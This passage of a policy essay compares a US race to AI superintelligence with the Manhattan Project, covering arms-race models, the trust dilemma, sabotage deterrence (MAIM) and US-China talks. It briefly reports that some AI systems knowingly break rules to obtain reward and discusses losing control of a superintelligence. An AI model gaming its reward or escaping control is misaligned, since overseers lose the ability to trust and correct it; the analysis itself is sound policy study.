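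The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. The B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis could not carry atomic weapons, and an airlift of food and coal beat the blockade. The bomb did let the United States send most of its army home while still promising to protect Western Europe, and it may have kept Stalin from shooting down the transport planes. Historians still argue about whether it deterred him, because nobody can observe attacks that didn't happen.

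Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly by passing bomb designs to Moscow. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate that the designs saved the Soviets one or two years, since they still had to find uranium and build reactors. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) stress that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even.

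American officials had expected the monopoly to end and had tried to trade it for international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would then only have to check whether anyone else was doing such work. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments for violators and barred any country from vetoing them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and working out inspection afterward.

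Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its work while the Americans kept their bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs and trust a closed country not to build any. Inspectors who could find a hidden uranium plant would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Stalin had ordered a full-scale programme in August 1945 and might not have given it up on any terms. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan ten to nothing in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

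### How the AI prize differs

| | The bomb in 1945 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | One weapon | A general-purpose technology |
| Who owns it | The American government | Companies and their investors |
| What a rival needs | Uranium, reactors and huge plants | Chips, data centres and often access to the leader's models |
| How long a rival took | Four years | Months, so far |
| Whether it obeys its owner | Yes | Not reliably |

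A bomb has one use, which benefits only the state that holds it, while much of the gain from AI goes to whoever uses it most widely. Katzke and Futerman concede this about AGI in their longer paper, *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). If AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, they expect other states to keep rough military parity with the leader.

Who owns a technology affects how easily rivals can study it. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, and the government that paid for it could keep the result to itself. The investors in Stargate, a private data-centre venture, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, and they expect a return. The companies that use those data centres will therefore sell access to their models, which is hard to do without letting rivals study them.

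Rivals copy in three main ways. They can use open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned). They can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other companies of doing. Or they can steal the weights, as Fuchs stole designs. Losing weights is worse for the victim than losing designs, because weights are the finished product and the thief needs only chips to run them.

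The atomic bomb had no aims of its own, so in 1945 the question of control was which people held it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung note that some AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. If much stronger systems do the same, a country could win the race and find that it cannot control what it built.

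### How far ahead the United States is

The most careful published estimate of China's lag in AI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its researchers combined scores from many tests into one index and measured how long Chinese models took to match each American advance. In January 2026 they reported an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had given his own judgement of three to six months in June 2025. Stanford University's AI Index compared models using users' votes between anonymous answers. By that measure, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

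All these figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and they compare only released models. An American developer that keeps its best model to itself has a longer lead than the index shows. The index probably also overstates the independent ability of developers that use distillation, because a model trained on a leader's answers can score well even if its makers couldn't produce the next advance themselves.

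The lead in chips is much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy at the time and may have overstated the gap. Even a smaller gap would matter, because a country with good models but few chips cannot run as many copies of them.

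### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

A seven-month lead is short compared with the four years of the atomic monopoly, but it would matter more if AI took over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI doing world-class research at perhaps a hundred times human speed. They assume that overall progress becomes only ten times faster, so that a decade of development takes a year. A seven-month lead would then equal almost six years of progress at the old pace, provided the rival doesn't speed up too.

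A warning about this comes from Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and, more unexpectedly, from Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, the executive whose advertisement told Trump that America must win the AI war. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could coerce others, for instance with a cyberweapon that shut down a country's infrastructure, but nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could ignore nuclear weapons too, perhaps by tracking every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

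Only the strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues report several doubts about it. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Submarines, for example, can change how they hide. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Even with plans for a perfect missile defence, a country could spend years procuring and building it. These doubts make a lasting monopoly less likely but don't rule it out. Rendall and colleagues themselves compare humans guessing what superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

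In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it won the AI race by a year or two. China would learn that the technology was possible and something about how to build it, and would start its own crash programme. Washington could attack that programme with hackers or air strikes, share the technology to appease China, or enjoy a year of fast growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern challenges those who want a race to name the option they have in mind and explain why a government would actually choose it.

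The question matters because the United States faced it before and never found an answer. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted one too. Gwern grants that an attack might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but adds that it was never going to happen, so the monopoly ended.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race, proposes that it use part of its lead to make the technology safe and the rest to negotiate international controls from a position of strength. Baruch tried something similar. A superintelligence might be a stronger bargaining chip than nine bombs, but the stronger it is, the more reason China has to act before negotiations begin. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China will neither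 attack first nor refuse to give in.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman turn this into a general argument. They accept, for the sake of argument, what advocates of racing believe, and try to show that these beliefs count against racing.

1. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the first state that develops it.
2. States understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.
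3. A rival that sees an American project getting close will therefore try to stop it, by force if necessary.
4. To outclass every rival, AI must improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to learn to control it. Losing control of something stronger than every army would be a catastrophe.
5. Whoever controls it could also dominate their own country, and no court or Congress could stop them.
6. Each state is therefore better off if nobody races, and will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will.

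Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack a US superintelligence project, and argue that none of them justifies racing. China might not notice how much superintelligence matters, but then the United States has nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but data centres are huge and spies got into even the Manhattan Project. Or China might think it could win, but that means the race is close and leaves no spare time for safety. Chinese espionage is also a problem for the United States, because success would erase its lead and failure would give China more reason to attack.

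The first way out of the argument is still partly open, because an advocate of racing could say that China does not yet take superintelligence seriously but will later, so the United States should finish before then. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. Still, they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over a shift in power during the Cuban missile crisis. An attack is therefore possible, but it follows less firmly from the premises than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

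The argument about control is stronger on how bad losing control would be than on how likely it is. If superintelligence can beat every army, then losing control of it is a catastrophe by definition. Its likelihood remains an open question. Katzke and Futerman take no position on it, arguing only that the speed needed to gain an advantage would make loss of control more likely. The danger to democracy depends on who runs the project and how. Careful design could reduce that danger, but would be hard to achieve in a secret crash programme.

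Whether these dangers justify holding back depends on how they compare with the danger of a rival building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States cares only about survival and considers losing control and Chinese dominance equally bad, it will build. But if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the United States would hold back.

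That is why they describe the situation as a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does. Using the numbers in their paper, a state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

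Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection would be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

The result depends mostly on the 2, the value of racing alone. If it were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival. If it were 10 or more, no level of confidence would be enough, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be fairly easy to control, and who wants dominance as well as survival, will set this value high and is not caught in the trap. Someone who fears loss of control will set it low, and the argument works well for them.

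Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They think a project would stand out because of its enormous data centres, but admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that large companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. The more immediate problem is that the data centres that would build superintelligence already serve paying customers, so an inspector would have to look inside them, which would reveal trade and military secrets along with any cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of this tradeoff between transparency and security, which the Baruch Plan also faced.

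The trap also applies only to those who expect a decisive advantage. The USCC's claim that the leader will benefit far into the century is about economic and military strength in general. A country can pursue that strength without racing to superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman themselves acknowledge.

### Spirals and deterrence

That argument depends on the assumption that states mainly want to survive. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why this assumption matters. Sometimes both states want only security, but the security dilemma drives them to arm anyway. This is called a spiral, and the usual example is the run-up to 1914. Sometimes one state wants to expand and takes restraint for weakness, as Hitler did after Munich. Then only deterrence works, which means the other state has to arm and make clear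 that it will fight.

Concessions calm an arms spiral but encourage an aggressor, while threats stop an aggressor but worsen a spiral. A government that cannot tell which it faces therefore has no safe policy. Since each side knows its own intentions are good, it tends to assume that the other side knows this too and is arming for some worse reason.

In 1978 Jervis added that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used to design drugs or cyberweapons. It also meets the first if superintelligence would be decisive, because the side that gets it first would have little to fear from retaliation.

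The evidence on Chinese spending and planning fits a spiral better than a determined bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing but may feel it has to if Americans keep saying it is. This doesn't show that Beijing would match American restraint, but it does make an American sprint a more doubtful response, because a sprint is a deterrence policy and could push China into racing.

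Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, had earlier put the spiral into mathematics. Let *x* and *y* be what two countries spend on arms. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each country spends more in response to the other's arms, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly each responds. The cost of its own arms holds each country back, and *a* and *b* measure that restraint. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that exist whatever the rival does. The build-up levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, which means the restraint from cost outweighs the response to the rival. If *kl* is greater and both countries have grievances, the build-up grows without limit.

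The table shows the spending of two identical countries, in billions of dollars, calculated one year at a time. Both start from zero, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10.

| Year | Stable (*k* = *l* = 0.5) | Runaway (*k* = *l* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

Both races have the same first year, so an observer could not tell from early figures which one was under way. Goodwill can also reverse the runaway case, but only if spending starts low enough. If the two countries have friendly feelings instead of grievances (*g* = *h* = −10), they disarm when they start out spending less than 50 but still race upwards when they start above it.

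Richardson fitted his model to the military budgets of the main European powers from 1909 to 1913. The fit was strikingly close, though it rested on only four points. He thought the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", rather than an inevitable outcome.

For AI, *k* and *l* probably differ a great deal between governments and companies. Developers respond to each other's models within weeks, and investors have long done little to restrain them. Beijing's known central spending has risen much less. The model also omits something important, a finish line, so neither side in it ever hurries or attacks because its rival is about to win.

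### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson thought that runaway arms races tended to end in war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tested this on 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 ended in war (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

Wallace's result did not hold up when Paul Diehl re-examined the cases in 1983. Wallace had split the world wars into pairs of countries, so one war counted many times, and his measure of an arms race could give a high score when only one of the two countries was arming quickly. Diehl merged the pairs and required both sides to be building up. He found that only 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars began without a mutual build-up.

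Later studies fell somewhere in between. Susan Sample found in 1997 that build-ups did make a dispute more likely to escalate, but that the effect was much weaker once countries had nuclear weapons. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found that established rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than those that were not. Katzke and Futerman cite that study to support their claim that arms races can cause conflict. It partly supports them, but countries also arm because they expect to fight, and no statistical study has fully separated conflict caused by arming from arming caused by expected conflict. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl concluded that arms races raised the risk mainly in long-running rivalries.

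The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes war less likely, according to Sample's evidence. Superintelligence is supposed to matter because it could remove that protection. That is the case people worry about most, and there is no historical data on it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Katzke and Futerman treat a Chinese attack on an American AI project as a danger of racing, but Hendrycks and colleagues see the same threat as a source of stability. They argue that no state will dare to try to seize superintelligence because its rivals would wreck the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which whoever attacks first will be destroyed in return.

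A state could sabotage a rival's AI project in stages, beginning by spying on its developers. It could then use hackers or insiders to spoil training runs secretly, and later move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. If all that failed, it could bomb the data centres or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the world, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

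*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. It recommends that they tell each other which acts would provoke which response, place large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to confirm that an ordinary AI service is nothing more. If this worked, threats between states would delay superintelligence without a treaty.

The idea has drawn a lot of criticism, including a reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and doubt even more that either country would bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, wrecked Iranian centrifuges but did not end Iran's enrichment programme. Iran also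 could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

MAIM has a deeper problem with timing, because a state that waits too long loses, since a rival with superintelligence may be beyond reach. A government would therefore have to act early, on weak evidence about what was happening inside a building. Under mutual assured destruction a state can wait, because its submarines survive a first strike and it can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a mistake like the bomber gap or the missile gap could start a war instead of wasting money on weapons.

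Hendrycks and colleagues fairly answer part of this by arguing that inspection would improve the evidence. But a country that agrees to inspection is already much of the way to an agreement on limits. MAIM may be most useful for persuading governments to negotiate, and it better explains why a secret American project would be dangerous than how to keep the peace once both countries are close.

### How Washington and Beijing have behaved

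In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published an essay that called for pacing and for tighter limits on selling chips to China. The Chinese commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers in support. One of them, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei admits pacing would eventually need Chinese cooperation yet is trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

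The ministry answered a private citizen as if he spoke for the White House. Jervis would lead us to expect this, because states seldom recognize disunity in a rival. The ministry's reading of the proposal is also reasonable, because a plan that slows everyone and keeps the leader ahead has the same flaw for Beijing that the Baruch Plan had for Moscow.

Less than two weeks later, Xi visited the White House and urged safeguards for AI, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In 1946, the country that was behind also asked for a ban, while the country that was ahead wanted to keep what it had. Xi's appeal is therefore only weak evidence that China would accept limits that hurt it.

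At the summit, the two countries did agree to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for telling each other about incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The term is mostly Trump's preferred name for AI, which both governments agreed to use, rather than a sign that they share a view of where AI is heading. The White House did not define "incident". Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, said that the dialogue must not drift towards "global governance". The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped them avoid misunderstandings but did not limit the weapons they built.

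In November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had told the public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

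Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

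Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC on his return. He said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, if both governments understand it in the same way. Neither government gives up much by agreeing, since few generals want to hand control of a war to a machine. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on a definition of an incident there would be a modest step, though it would require each government to say what it fears.

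## Estimating how much urgency speeds research

A country could be right about the prize and right that its rival is racing for it, yet gain nothing from wartime urgency if urgency doesn't speed up research. The Manhattan Project was both urgent and fast. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico two years and seven months after Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942. But the project also had enormous funds, an unusual share of the world's best physicists and a sound theory of fission, so we can't tell from its speed alone how much fear of the enemy contributed.

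### How the Manhattan Project went fast

American work on the atomic bomb was slow for the first two years. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb, and he set up a small committee, whose first grant was $6,000. The work grew only after Americans saw "enthusiastic calculations from the United Kingdom", according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). British scientists had calculated in 1941 that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, so an aircraft could carry one.

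Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so it is very hard to separate. The alternative was plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. By the spring of 1942 the scientists were considering three methods of separation and two types of reactor, and could not tell which of the five would work soonest. They recommended pursuing all five at once, whereas in peacetime they would have tested them all and built the best. They soon dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, and later added another. Three separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, eventually worked in sequence, each enriching the uranium further, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium.

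The project also built plants before anyone knew they would work. Construction of the largest separation plant began before its key part, a metal barrier full of microscopic holes, existed in usable form. At Hanford, the chemical company DuPont started building the first full-size reactor before the pilot reactor had run. When the big reactor started up in September 1944, it soon shut down because one of its by-products was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. DuPont's engineers had left room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for, and the extra fuel got it running again.

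The army was the only customer for all this work, and it did not have to sell the bomb or make it cheap. The project had the highest priority rating in the war economy, and when copper ran short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to make coils for its magnets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the original cost estimate for 1942 to 1944 at about $148 million and the final cost by 1946 at $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

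Wellerstein reports that around 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb. At its peak, in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The project could spend most of its money on factories because physicists already knew roughly what the factories had to produce.

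### What fear of Germany added

Szilard feared a German bomb in 1939, and such fear led scientists to ask for a bomb project, but at first they got only a committee. Large funding came only after British calculations gave evidence that a bomb was feasible. Once scientists had that evidence, the war made Roosevelt willing to gamble on the project.

The fear had largely faded by the end of 1944, but the work did not slow down, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than between that surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima. Americans were still dying in the war against Japan, which gave the staff a reason to hurry even without a rival's bomb to race against.

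The British government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, five years and nine months later, which is a little over twice as long as the American sprint. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew that the design worked, which should have made them faster. But they had far less money, in a country close to bankruptcy. The factor of two is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of urgency, and it includes the effect of money. The Soviet Union had plenty of urgency and money, as well as the American design, and still took four years.

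### The rest of the wartime research

The bomb project was one of many wartime research programmes. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, began the atomic work and handed it to the army. It also ran programmes on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and fuses that set off a shell near its target. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, the economists Gross and Sampat argue that people who want to copy wartime research often invoke the Manhattan Project when they should look to the OSRD. The OSRD asked the armed forces what they needed, signed more than 2,200 contracts with universities and companies, often paid for rival approaches to the same problem, and stayed involved until the product reached the troops. It spent roughly half a billion dollars, about a quarter of what the bomb cost.

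*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) links the OSRD's contracts to patents and compares places and technologies that got a lot of its work with those that got little. The OSRD's work set off clusters of high-tech invention across the country, with more new companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This is strong evidence that a burst of public research money can have lasting benefits. It is weaker evidence about urgency, because the whole country was at war and the places compared differed in how much money they received, not in how frightened they were.

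Penicillin shows more directly what urgency could and couldn't do. Companies already knew that a mould produced the drug, and with government help they found better strains and grew them in huge tanks. By the Normandy landings of June 1944, they had made enough for the Allied wounded. Meanwhile, about a thousand British and American chemists tried to make penicillin without the mould, and failed. A small group at MIT achieved the first complete synthesis in 1957. Both wartime efforts were under the same pressure, but only the growers had a method they could scale up.

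### Apollo, energy and cancer

The Congressional Research Service study, by Deborah Stine, asks whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo were good models for energy research. In 2008 dollars, the three efforts cost:

| | Total | Years | Average per year | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 0.4% |
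| Energy research at its height, 1975–80 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.1% |

Apollo's budget peaked in 1966 at $3 billion in nominal dollars, or 2.2 per cent of federal spending. At its height, energy research received as much per year as Apollo did on average, though this was a smaller share of a larger economy. Most people consider energy research much less successful than Apollo.

Stine puts the difference down to goals and customers. Everyone could tell whether an astronaut had landed on the moon and come back. Energy research had to produce fuel that was secure, cheap and clean, and these goals often conflicted. A 2009 bill for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" listed seven goals, from cheaper cars to nuclear fusion. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, whereas households and companies had to be persuaded to buy energy technology.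 Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes a 2010 paper that makes the same point about climate policy. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980 to back plants too risky for private industry, closed in 1986, after oil had become cheap again.

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research and for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the moon. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. But nobody yet knew how a normal cell turns cancerous, and cancer proved to be many diseases. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because of better treatment, some of which grew out of the research. Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call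 the war on cancer a failure. It was not a failure as an investment in knowledge, but it started decades too early for a sprint to a cure.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The development of Covid-19 vaccines is the closest recent match for the Manhattan Project's speed, though it had no human enemy. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December Britain and the United States had authorised a vaccine. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

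The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, used Groves's methods. It backed six vaccines of three types and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This saved months because companies normally wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. Several vaccine candidates outside the programme failed, as did some early methods for the bomb.

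But much of the science was finished before the emergency. Researchers had spent years studying two related coronaviruses and knew which protein a vaccine should target and how to hold it in the right shape. They had also worked on messenger RNA, the genetic material in two of the vaccines, since the 1990s. It was easy to tell whether a vaccine worked, and trials produced results within months because so many people were catching the virus. HIV vaccine research began without that preparation, and there is still no approved vaccine, although in 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing within about two years.

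### What pressure does to the people doing the work

So far, "urgency" has mostly meant that a government is willing to pay for several approaches and build early. It can also mean pressure on individual researchers, which has different effects.

In a study published in 2002, Teresa Amabile of Harvard Business School and colleagues had 177 people on 22 project teams at seven American companies keep a daily diary. From more than 9,000 entries, they found that people were 45 per cent less likely to think creatively on the most pressured days than on other days. The effect carried over to the next day or two. People often felt more creative under pressure and did get a lot done, which may be why managers believe in deadlines.

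People could still be creative under heavy pressure when they believed in the work and could spend most of the day on one task without interruption. Amabile's example was the engineers who improvised an air filter for the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970. Such days were rare in the diaries, where pressure came far more often with meetings, scattered tasks and changes of plan.

Markus Baer and Greg Oldham found in 2006 that employees under moderate pressure did the most creative work, but only if they were open to new experiences and the people around them supported creativity. None of this research followed people at war, and the diary study could not assign pressure at random. Still, the research suggests that Los Alamos may have worked partly because it was isolated and had a single purpose, conditions that are harder for a government to copy than the project's budget.

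### When a sprint can work

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could achieve AGI. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to spend the money on. They say that such a problem has a small "surface area", meaning that there are few places where extra people and money can help. As theory improves, the problem breaks up into parts that different teams can solve at the same time. When the surface area is big enough for a huge budget to bring success within a few years, the field is on what they call the "runway".

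Their idea explains the historical cases well, but two more conditions seem to matter. One is a clear test of success, which energy research lacked. The other is slack, meaning people and factories that a government can move to the project. In 1942 the US government could stop civilian car production and use the factories for the war.

| | Known route | Could money relieve the bottleneck? | Clear test | Slack |
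|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes, by 1942 | Mostly | Yes | A lot |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fair amount |
| 1970s energy research | Several, for conflicting goals | Partly | No | Some |
| War on cancer | No | No | Yes, but slow | Some |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes, within months | A fair amount |
| AI in 2026 | Partly | Only slowly | For each step, not for AGI | Little |

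Governments can start a research sprint too early. Levin and Maas give the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which an American defence agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing something like AGI. They suggest that even if nine sprints out of ten start too early, the tenth could still succeed.

Levin and Maas name six signs that the runway is near. The field would have a list of sub-problems that together amount to AGI, and researchers could predict how much progress a given amount of data or computing would produce. Progress would depend more on equipment than on rare talent. Researchers would have several approaches to try in parallel, and experiments would produce results quickly. Well-informed companies and governments would also start to spend as if AGI were within reach.

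In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. Developers now spend many times as much, which is evidence that it now has. They also test many ideas in parallel and can predict fairly well how much more data and computing will improve a model. Developers still lack an agreed list of what remains before AGI, so a missing idea could hold them up. But the field looks much more like nuclear physics in 1942 than it did in 2020.

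### The money is already there

Levin and Maas set no exact size for an AGI sprint. Very roughly, they expected it to need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they considered effectively beyond the means of private companies. For scale, they pointed to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, whose peak share of GDP would have come to some $80 billion a year in 2020. American GDP is now roughly $32 trillion a year, so the same share would be:

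0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investment, mostly in data centres, and planned to spend more in 2026. As a share of the economy, the four companies were already spending at about three times the peak rate of the Manhattan Project. AI sales may sustain this spending, since AI companies use their revenue to pay for more computing. Todd (2026) calculated in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

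This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' research spending, because they use many of the data centres to serve customers rather than for research. Outside analysts estimate that OpenAI spent only about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. That spending has surely grown a great deal since, but $128 billion a year for research alone would still be a big increase for any one developer, if the money could buy what the researchers needed.

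### Chips and electricity

Above all, they need chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and a new chip factory takes several years to build and equip. A large sum from Washington would raise the price of this year's chips before it produced many more. Giving some orders priority would not help much either. Groves took copper and steel from other uses, but the buyers first in line for AI chips are already AI developers. The "DX rating" that the USCC recommended would mostly move chips from one developer to another, and it binds American suppliers, not Taiwanese ones.

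A government could do more about electricity. A large training centre can use as much power as a city, and developers often wait years for a grid connection or for turbines to generate their own electricity. A president or Congress can shorten the permit process, which developers cannot do by spending more. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and their power supplies. This kind of urgency costs little and addresses a real cause of delay, though new power lines and turbines would still take years.

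### AI that does AI research

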